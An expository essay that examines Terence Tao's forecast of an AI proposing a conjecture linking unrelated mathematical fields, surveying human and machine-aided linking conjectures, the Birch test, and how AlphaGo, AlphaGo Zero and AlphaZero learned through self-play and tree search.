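# What a surprising AI discovery in mathematics or science would look like, and how AlphaZero shaped forecasts of its arrival

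## The question put to Terence Tao, and the ideas needed to follow it

In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked the mathematician Terence Tao in what year he would wake up to news of an AI breakthrough and be really surprised. Tao is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal in 2006 and has worked on subjects from prime numbers to the equations of fluid flow. Fridman compared the breakthrough he had in mind to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surprised people who knew the game. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, Tao replied that "this decade" he could see an AI conjecturing a connection between two things that people had thought unrelated. He added that the conjecture would have "a real chance of being correct and meaningful".

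The exchange took less than a minute and neither man defined his terms, but the answer contains four conditions.

The date is the least precise of them. "This decade" ends with 2029, or with 2030 if decades are counted from year one, and if it meant "within ten years" the deadline would be 2035. As of December 2026, none of those dates has passed. Tao also gave no probability. "I can see it" is weaker than "I expect it", so his remark is not a median forecast.

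The link also has to be new, judged by what people believed beforehand. Another parallel between two subjects that mathematicians already knew to be related would not qualify, however clever. Tao spoke of "things", which could be as small as two formulas or as large as two branches of mathematics.

He required only that the conjecture have a real chance of being correct. The AI does not have to prove anything, and the event could still count if the conjecture were shown to be false years later.

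"Meaningful" is the hardest condition to define. The nearest thing to a definition comes from a talk Tao gave a year later, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. According to the Simons Foundation's summary, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he argued that a successful result is one that other people value and want to use in their own work. He was talking about solved problems, but the same standard fits a conjecture well enough, in that other mathematicians have to care whether it is true.

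Two terms will save repetition. A *linking conjecture* is a conjecture that asserts a relation between objects of two fields that nobody had previously thought connected. *The milestone* is the event Tao described, an AI system proposing a linking conjecture that is new, probably true and important to experts. ("Probably true" is slightly stricter than his own wording.)

Fridman's first reaction was that this sounded "kind of doable". Tao answered that the models of the day struggled a lot. He said physicists dream of feeding a machine their data and getting back a new law of nature, but the systems of 2025 had trouble recovering even the old laws. When one did succeed, there was always the suspicion that the law had been in its training text. He attributed part of the difficulty to missing data. Nobody has a million universes with a million different laws for a system to learn from. In mathematics,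 journals print the theorems and the conjectures that somebody eventually settled, but mathematicians don't publish the proposals that looked good at first, turned out wrong and needed repair, which they find embarrassing. Tao called these proposals the "negative space" of the subject, and joked that an AI would have to go through graduate school to learn them. He offered no experiment to support this diagnosis, but it does explain why he picked the making of conjectures as the thing to watch.

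### Conjectures, proofs and the programs that check them

A *conjecture* is a precise mathematical statement that someone has proposed, and usually believes, but nobody has proved. A standard example is the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A *proof* is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the statement, with no case left out. Examples cannot replace a proof, because a claim that a computer has confirmed for every number up to a trillion can still fail at the next one.

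A *counterexample* is a case where a claim fails, and one is enough to disprove the claim. Tao told Fridman about a puzzle that the Japanese mathematician Soichi Kakeya set around 1918, which is to turn a needle to face the other way while sweeping out as little area as possible. For a while people thought a kind of three-point turn was the best way. Then Abram Besicovitch found how to turn the needle with a great many small back-and-forth movements, so that it sweeps out as little area as one likes.

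A *formal proof* is written in a language strict enough for a program to check every step. *Lean* is one such language. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A small program called the kernel checks each proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have rewritten the kernel in several programming languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

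Lean's strictness makes formalising a proof slow. Tao's first attempt, in the autumn of 2023, was to formalise a simple ten-page paper of his own. He thought it might take a week, but it took nearly a month. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how he had to search for a ready-made lemma to establish that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, and how his code kept failing because he had written "3" without specifying which number system it belonged to. Lean also confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out.

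A *large language model* is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes out a solution to a problem in the same way, which doesn't guarantee that each step follows from the one before. In 2025 Tao complained that the resulting proofs could look flawless yet contain mistakes no human would make. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If a model has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, it completes a 20-step proof without error about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power 20), and a 100-step proof fewer than three times in 100,000.

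*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. The scores must be reliable and easy to produce. Tao pointed out to Fridman that a problem with a numerical answer provides such a score, and so does a formal proof, because Lean can check whether it is correct. An informal proof needs a human grader, and nobody can hire enough graders for billions of attempts. Conjectures are even harder to score. Lean can check that a conjecture is a well-formed statement, but it can't determine whether the conjecture is true without a proof or disproof, and it can't assess whether the conjecture is worth caring about at all.

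### Where AI mathematics stands in December 2026

Tao was describing the systems of mid-2025, and his description is badly out of date. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem solved by one, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to disprove the decades-old Jacobian conjecture. In September OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and in October it released some 700 further results together. By mid-October AI had also proved a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann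 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Then on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude and which fills 17 million lines of the formal language Lean. The next day the volunteers and developers who work on Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Seventeen months earlier, in the conversation with Fridman, Tao had called problems of that kind "so far out of reach". *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) indicates that the answer is still under debate. People had posed all of these famous problems before any machine worked on them.

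### Four things that can surprise an expert

Mathematicians may call a result surprising because they had expected the opposite or had never thought of the statement, because the method was unexpected, because they thought the result was decades away, or because a machine produced it.

Hardly anyone was surprised that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but a great many people were surprised by when it was proved. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it governs how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Mathematicians had assumed it was true for decades, as Understanding AI notes. As late as August 2026, James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American, in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, that he saw "no pathway" from the AI approaches then in use to the full hypothesis. In November he was 98 or 99% certain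 that Alpöge's proof was correct.

The method is harder to judge. Claude suggested a chain of transformations whose length, for a sum over numbers up to X, is the square root of X. Alpöge wrote that this suggestion would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he acknowledged in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The argument is so long and rough that, for now, the claim that its method is shocking rests mostly on the word of Alpöge, who steered the work.

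Alessandro Maria Masullo has an unfinished rival draft of some 900 pages, which he wrote without AI assistance. If he had completed a correct proof first, on the same day in November, the statement would have been just as unsurprising and the date just as startling, but nobody would have had to revise their opinion of AI.

The Jacobian conjecture, by contrast, turned out to be false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains a conjecture as something that mathematicians believe to be true, so at least part of the surprise came from the result itself. That part would have been there even if a graduate student had found the disproof with a pencil.

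Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the famous move that AlphaGo played in its Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. His reason is that AI has now overtaken people in perhaps the hardest mental pursuit, so the surprise he describes is at what the machine can do. Tao's answer to Fridman was about a surprising statement, a relation that nobody had suspected. A proof of an old conjecture does not by itself provide that kind of surprise, however surprising its timing, because mathematicians already had the statement.

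In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. A proof might therefore contain an unsuspected connection that no person or machine had conjectured. It is unclear from Tao's 2025 wording whether such a connection would count.

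### Measuring a surprise in bits

Information theory has a measure for the size of a surprise. The *surprisal* of an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that somebody gave it beforehand:

s = −log₂ p

Surprise is measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a probability of one half and carries 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. An event that a forecaster gave a 10% chance carries 3.3 bits when it happens, and one given a 0.05% chance, or 1 in 2,000, carries about 11.

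Both figures come from real forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, interviewed superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. They put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. The Millennium problems are seven questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The 0.05% was Claude's estimate of the chance that such an effort would succeed. In that forecast, which the newsletter thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Reviewing the forecast later, Claude judged that its largest mistake was missing the hint in the question, since people rarely ask for such a number unless something may have happened already.

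The proof's 11 bits of surprise for Claude and 3.3 for the superforecasters aren't directly comparable, because the two answered different questions. The superforecasters' question covered several problems. Claude's covered only 40 days, and a shorter window makes any event less probable. At the same rate, Claude's 0.05% becomes about 0.46% over a full year, which is 7.8 bits, so the short window alone accounts for roughly three of the 11 bits.

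Surprisal also depends on a person's prior beliefs and on how the event is described. If a mathematician was 99% sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and gave a 10% chance to a proof by the end of the year, then a proof within the year would carry two different surprisals for that person. Learning that the hypothesis is true would carry about 0.01 bits, and learning that it was proved by the end of the year would carry about 3.3 bits.

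That helps explain why Tao, when Fridman asked what would surprise him, named something he could already see coming. He could expect a machine to connect two fields without knowing which two. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave this milestone an even chance within the decade. Its arrival would then give him one bit of information. If mathematics is divided into 60 fields, there are 1,770 possible pairs, and if all of them seemed equally likely, learning which pair the machine had connected would add 10.8 bits.

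Counting bits cannot replace judgement here, though. A program that picked two fields at random and declared them related would score the same 10.8 bits for its choice of pair, but no mathematician would be interested. The conjecture must also meet the conditions Tao added when Fridman admired the idea, that it be correct and meaningful.

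## What counts as a conjecture linking unrelated fields

People have conjectured links between unrelated fields without AI, and three of these conjectures are understood well enough to serve as a standard for judging a machine's.

### Three links that people found

In 1978 the mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884 is one more than 196,883. The two numbers came from parts of mathematics with no known connection.

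The smaller number comes from group theory, the study of symmetry. A group is a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same. Finite groups are built from simple groups. Nearly all of these belong to regular families, but 26 don't, and the largest of the 26 is the Monster, with about 8 × 10^53 elements. The symmetries of a square act on a two-dimensional plane. The smallest space on which the Monster can act without leaving every point fixed has 196,883 dimensions. When McKay made his remark, nobody had proved that the Monster existed.

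The larger number comes from the j-function, which mathematicians had studied since the nineteenth century because its value stays the same under an infinite family of changes to its input. As a series in a variable q it begins

j = 1/q + 744 + 196884q + 21493760q² + …

McKay's extra 1 is also a dimension, that of the trivial case. John Thompson tried the next coefficient and found that 21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, where 21,296,876 is the dimension of the next smallest space on which the Monster acts. In 1979 John Conway and Simon Norton turned these sums into a precise conjecture. It says that the Monster acts on an infinite sequence of spaces whose dimensions are the coefficients of j (leaving out the constant 744). It also says that every element of the Monster produces its own series, which is a function of the same special kind as j. They called the conjecture "monstrous moonshine",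 partly because it sounded absurd. Richard Borcherds proved it in 1992, using tools that came partly from string theory.

The next example concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² + y = x³ − x². Number theorists pick a prime p and count the pairs (x, y) for which both sides leave the same remainder on division by p. If N is that count plus one extra solution "at infinity", they record the number

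a_p = p + 1 − N

For this curve the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 give −2, −1, 1 and −2. Now take a product that makes no mention of any curve, q(1−q)²(1−q²)²(1−q³)²… times (1−q¹¹)²(1−q²²)²…, and multiply it out:

q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ + …

The coefficients of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷ are −2, −1, 1 and −2, and the agreement continues for every prime. The product is a *modular form*, a highly symmetric function like j. Yutaka Taniyama suggested in 1955 that elliptic curves in general have matching modular forms, and Goro Shimura helped make the suggestion precise. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet showed that it implies Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles, with Richard Taylor's help, then proved enough of it to prove the theorem, and by 2001 others had completed the proof for all elliptic curves with rational coefficients.

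Hugh Montgomery's link came out of a conversation over tea. In 1972 he was studying the gaps between the zeros of the zeta function, the function that the Riemann hypothesis is about. If the average gap is 1, he conjectured, then pairs of zeros at a distance u occur with density

1 − (sin πu / πu)²

At u = 0.1 this is about 0.03, so pairs that close are about 3% as common as they would be if the zeros fell at random. Montgomery described the formula to the physicist Freeman Dyson at the Institute for Advanced Study. Dyson recognised it from the theory of random matrices, large square tables of random numbers that physicists used to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Andrew Odlyzko later computed millions of zeros and found a close match. Around 2000, Jon Keating and Nina Snaith used random matrices to predict averages of the zeta function that number theorists had not been able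 to work out.

### Tests drawn from these examples

In all three examples, the link is part of the statement. The moonshine conjecture, for example, can't be stated without mentioning both the Monster and the j-function. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and elliptic curves and modular forms appear only in the proof. A proof that borrows tools from another field can be a great achievement, and it may rest on a linking conjecture, as Wiles's did, but that doesn't make the theorem a linking conjecture. The Erdős unit distance result is also a case of borrowed tools, since the AI applied methods from algebraic number theory to a question about points in a plane.

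The two fields should also have had little prior contact, though this is a matter of degree. The Monster and the j-function had none, but modular forms grew out of the study of elliptic functions, and Martin Eichler had already established the match for the curve above in 1954. Taniyama's new suggestion was that it should hold for curves in general. So the test should be whether the particular relation is new, not only whether the fields had prior contact.

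Numerical checks should support the conjecture, and they are stronger evidence the more ways they could have failed. Any large number can be written as a multiple of 196,883 plus enough ones. Thompson's sum was impressive because it needed only three terms, and because further coefficients were also short sums of the Monster's dimensions.

Finally, a good link leads to further results. This takes time, about thirty years in the case of Taniyama and Fermat. Anyone who judges an AI's conjecture in the year it appears has to rely on experts' guesses about where it will lead.

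Searching published papers can produce something that looks very similar. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Other papers reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, in which the fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tended to have viscous blood and platelets that clumped easily. The two groups of authors hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help the patients, and a small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped those whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

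Swanson's new idea joined two fields that had almost no contact. In medicine that is a real discovery, because two plausible steps don't guarantee that the treatment works. But both halves of his argument were already in print, and blood viscosity was the middle term that connected them. In mathematics, if one paper proves that A implies B and another proves that B implies C, then A implies C is a corollary that nobody had written down. McKay had no middle term to look up. A language model that has read most of the literature is well placed to make matches like Swanson's, which is a reason to check whether the middle term was already in print before calling an AI's proposal a linking conjecture.

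### Knots and hyperbolic geometry

The first hard case is a result from the AI company DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes it along with a second project.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an *invariant* is a quantity that stays the same however you move or stretch the loop. Some invariants are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, with a definite volume and definite lengths. Other invariants are algebraic, such as the *signature*, a whole number that carries information about surfaces in four dimensions. The mathematicians suspected that the geometry and the algebra were related in a way nobody had found.

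To look for the relation, they computed both kinds of invariant for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. They then used *supervised learning*, which trains a system on examples that come with the right answer, to teach a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements alone. On knots outside its training data, the network was right 78% of the time, against 25% for a baseline guess, and was never off by more than 2. The geometry therefore contained information about the signature, though the network gave no formula for it.

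The next step was *attribution*, which estimates how much each input matters to a prediction. For every input x_i the team averaged the size of the slope of the network's error L over the whole dataset X:

r_i = (1/|X|) Σ |∂L/∂x_i|

The three measurements that stood out were a real number λ and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, which together describe the shape of a tube around the knot. A new network given only these three did as well as the first.

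People then combined the three numbers into a quantity they named the *natural slope*, the real part of λ/μ. If you start on a short loop around the tube and travel along the tube's surface at right angles to the loop until you meet it again, the natural slope is how far you have wound around the tube. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%, so the network no longer added anything.

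The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature. For one knot with 12 crossings, the signature is −8 and the slope is about −18.6. The team conjectured that the gap is never more than a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Several large datasets supported this, and it was false. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, show how it fails. Take three strands of a suitable knot that run in the same direction and give them q full twists. The slope changes by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap grows with q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. The team then looked for counterexamples among some 36,000 knots built from braids for the purpose. The version that they could prove has an extra factor:

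|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here inj(K), the injectivity radius, is roughly the radius of the largest ball that fits in the space around the knot, away from the tube, without overlapping itself. It is small for the heavily twisted knots, which makes the bound large enough to hold for them. The constant c must be at least 0.234, and the data suggest that 0.3 may be enough.

The result is a good link between the two fields. Its statement contains both the signature and the geometry, and its consequences include a lower bound on the complexity of certain four-dimensional surfaces, which seems to be the first such information obtained from hyperbolic geometry. The numerical evidence was good, but so was the evidence for the false first version, because knots that violate that version are rare in a random sample.

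Opinions can differ on whether two fields with prior contact count as unrelated. DeepMind (2021) claimed that existing theory had not suggested a relation between a knot's signature and its geometry. But knot theorists already had the volume conjecture, which relates the hyperbolic volume to a different algebraic invariant. Live Science's *DeepMind cracks 'knot' conjecture that bedeviled mathematicians for decades* also reports that mathematicians had thought some relationship might exist. The knot result still qualifies by the standard that admits elliptic curves and modular forms, since this particular relation was new.

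The conjecture does not count as an example of the milestone because the AI did not propose it. People chose the two families of invariants and picked the signature as the target, partly because it is a whole number and easy to compute. They also defined the slope, wrote down the conjecture, refuted it and proved its replacement. The network showed that there was a relationship to find and picked out three measurements from a longer list.

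### Murmurations of elliptic curves

The murmurations came from an attempt to predict the *rank* of an elliptic curve. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions in fractions. A curve of higher rank has infinitely many, and the rank measures how large that infinite set is. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve. According to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, the rank is determined by a function built from the numbers a_p. Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer found this link between algebra and analysis around 1960 with the help of an early computer in Cambridge.

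In *Murmurations* (2026), He, Lee and colleagues describe how they found the new pattern. A simple statistical model given the a_p of a curve could tell rank 0 from rank 1 with 96% precision, and rank 1 from rank 2 with 99.9%. According to the University of Westminster (2024), where one of them works, this accuracy puzzled the researchers, and they asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find the cause. One of their tools was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most from curve to curve. In their 2022 paper, *Murmurations of elliptic curves*, they plotted the weights against the primes, and the weights rose and fell in a wave.

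Plain averaging shows the same wave. The method is to take all curves whose conductor, a measure of complexity, lies in a given range, separate those of even rank from those of odd rank, and average a_p over each group at each prime. For conductors from 200 to 400, the averages at p = 13 are 0.77 for even rank and −2.26 for odd. At p = 53 they are −1.48 and 1.51, so the order has reversed. This was unexpected because number theorists believed that curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions for each prime, which would keep their a_p low. Even more surprisingly, if one moves to larger conductors and stretches the range of primes to match, the peaks and crossings stay in the same places, even though the curves are entirely different. The researchers named the pattern after the flocks of starlings it resembles.

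The numerical evidence for the pattern is excellent, and within a few years mathematicians had proved versions of it for several related families, including Dirichlet characters and modular forms. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that proofs came first for such families because they have trace formulae, which make the averages computable. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) reports that nobody has yet proved an explicit formula for the wave in elliptic curves themselves.

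It is much more doubtful that the murmurations link two unrelated fields. They relate the rank of a curve to its a_p, as the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture had done some sixty years earlier. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted the wave in the data they had. The murmurations are a fine discovery, a surprising pattern within a known relation, but they don't link unrelated fields as the moonshine conjecture did.

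The original discovery of murmurations may not have been a conjecture. *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) notes that there were as yet no theorems, conjectures or heuristic predictions for the first experiments with elliptic curves. The discoverers had a striking picture, and others found precise statements that closely resembled it and could be proved.

He and colleagues also claim, more boldly, that if Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had never made their conjecture, an experiment like theirs would probably have uncovered it. That would be a genuine link found with a machine. But the researchers had the benefit of hindsight. They already knew that the a_p were the right inputs and that the rank was the right thing to predict, which is most of the conjecture.

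### The Birch test

In 2023 a group of mathematicians and physicists in Cambridge watched a recorded lecture by Birch and, half-jokingly, named a test for AI discovery after him. Yang-Hui He, in *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics*, sets out its three criteria:

- *Automatic*: the AI makes the discovery from patterns in data without human intervention.
- *Interpretable*: the statement is precise, and a mathematician couldn't tell it from a colleague's.
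- *Non-trivial*: the community of experts finds it worth working on.

The wording has shifted over the years. *Mathematics* (2025) is stricter about automation and does not allow people to choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. On that reading, almost nothing could qualify, because someone always decides what to run.

In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, He (2026) judges that no major conjecture raised by AI has met all three criteria. In his view, his own early work fails on interpretability, because its networks predicted properties of geometric shapes very accurately but yielded no formula. The murmurations fail on automation, because he and his colleagues were "mucking about with the discovery process". The knot result fails on non-triviality, because its discoverers could prove it themselves.

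These verdicts come from someone who helped devise the test and co-discovered the murmurations, the case he thinks came closest to passing. The reason for failing the knot result is also odd, because how long a conjecture resists proof is some evidence of its difficulty but little evidence of its importance. It will be even less informative if the AI systems of 2026 can prove a deep conjecture within days of its appearance. A better complaint about the knot result would be that few people have built on it, and He's earlier article lists insufficient influence as another possible reason for failing.

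The Birch test and the milestone also have different requirements. An AI that found the murmurations entirely on its own would pass the Birch test without having connected two fields. If people picked the data and an AI then proposed the relation between slope and signature, it would fail the strict form of the test but still come close to what Tao described to Fridman.

People still have to make all these judgements. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that most conjectures AI generates are trivial, already known or false, and that experts decide which to pursue. Das (2026) proposes in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* to replace part of this judgement with a number. The method turns statements into points in space and measures where a new one lies relative to a cluster of known conjectures. It is hard to see how moonshine would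 have scored on this measure, since it resembled no other conjecture in 1979.

He also applies the test to the problems solved in summer 2026, including the unit distance result, although the test was meant for conjectures rather than solutions. He finds the solutions automatic, interpretable and nontrivial, and adds that he has not yet asked Birch whether they make him happy.

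## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned, and why Go experts were surprised

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, the program in Fridman's question, in December 2017. The shock Go players remember best came almost two years earlier, from DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo had begun by copying human players, but AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned Go without any human games. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

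### AlphaGo

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences of moves. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, so the same estimate gives about 10^123.

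No computer can check all of these in either game. Chess programs looked some way ahead and then scored the position with a human-written formula based on the number of pieces, the safety of the king and other factors. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody found a formula that worked for Go. The best Go programs before AlphaGo used *Monte Carlo tree search*. They built a tree of possible continuations and scored a position by finishing the game many times with fast, partly random moves and counting the wins. They reached the level of a strong amateur.

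*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to reduce how much it had to search. A *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. A *value network* estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

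AlphaGo's team first trained a policy network to imitate human players by predicting their moves in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. The network predicted the move correctly 57% of the time on games outside its training data, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. This stage took four weeks on 50 graphics processors, according to a set of *AlphaGo tutorial slides*.

In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, and the team adjusted it so that moves from games it had won became more likely. After about a week, this copy won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only by imitation. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move and the network looked no moves ahead.

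The value network was harder to train. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the network could recognise the game without learning to judge the position. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the self-play network generate 30 million games and trained the value network on a single position from each. This brought the errors to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was now memorising very little.

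In actual play, the network trained to imitate human moves guided the search better than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that human moves cover a range of promising options, whereas self-play had led the other network to favour a single move. AlphaGo therefore relied on human games both for its training and for deciding where to search.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board. Brundage points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Fan did win two of five informal games with less thinking time. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, according to course notes from the University of Alberta.

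### The self-play loop in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, and knows only the rules. A single network does the work of both policy and value, and there are no random playouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out a loop with four steps:

1. The network takes a position and gives a list of move probabilities, p, and a value, v, between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win).
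2. A tree search uses p and v to explore continuations. It produces a second list of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p, and the program picks its move from π.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, and every position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π, and v closer to z. The new network then plays the next batch of games.

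The search finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict what the search will find, so the next search starts from a better guess and goes further. The third step keeps the loop from merely confirming its own mistakes, because the rules of Go determine who won, whatever the network predicted. Even a game of random moves has a winner, so the program can learn from its first games.

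### How the search picks a move

The search consists of many simulations, 1,600 for each move in AlphaGo Zero's first training run. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the search tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position once. The search then adds the result to the average for every move along the path, from the point of view of the player who made that move.

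At each position on the way, the simulation follows the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. P(a) is the *prior*, the probability that the network assigned to the move before any search. n(a) is the move's visits, the number of earlier simulations that chose it, and N is the total visits for all moves from the position. The exploration constant c sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has rarely tried.

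Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 1.5 (all the numbers in this example are illustrative). One move has a value of 0.5, a prior of 0.4 and 80 of the visits. It scores

0.5 + 1.5 × 0.4 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.57

Another move has no visits yet, so its value is set to 0, and its prior is 0.05. It scores

0 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 1 = 0.75

If no other move scores higher, the search tries the unvisited move next, even though the established move looks good and the network gave the unvisited one only one-eighth of its probability. After that visit, the new move's exploration term falls by about half, to 0.38. If the resulting position were bad, with a value of −0.2, the move's total score would be 0.18 and the search would return to the established move. If the value were 0.3, the total would be 0.68 and the search would try the new move again.

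When the search ends, the program turns the visit counts into π. If the search stopped after those first 100 visits, the established move would have 80 of them, so its probability in π would be 0.8. The network had given it 0.4, so training would push the network's probability for that move up.

### What the network learns from each position

Training reduces a quantity called the *loss*, which measures how far the network was from its targets:

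l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The second term is the sum, over all legal moves, of the search's probability times the logarithm of the network's probability, with the sign reversed. It is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. Suppose there were only two moves, and the search gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The second term would be 0.69 if the network gave each move 0.5, and 0.50, the lowest possible for that target, if the network matched the search.

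In the last term, θ is all the weights in the network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and k is a small constant. The term discourages large weights, which helps prevent the kind of memorising that spoiled AlphaGo's first value network. Training computes how l would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers l.

### What self-play achieved without human games

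AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee, and at 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. It ran on four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

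Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the improvement to the program no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge". There is decent evidence for this, because the team also trained the same kind of network to predict expert moves. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating that network within 24 hours, even though it played less like a human and remained worse at predicting professionals' moves.

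AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to favor previously unknown variations. Oddly, it learned to handle ladders, simple capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things beginners learn.

The finished program still relied heavily on search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, it was rated 5,185. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui.

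### AlphaZero and three different games

Go suits this kind of network well. The rules are the same everywhere on the board, and rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples. In chess, pawns only move forward, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and many games are draws. AlphaZero therefore does not use symmetry, and it estimates the expected result, counting a draw as 0, whereas AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning. AlphaZero also updates one network continuously, while AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only when a challenger won at least 55% of their games.

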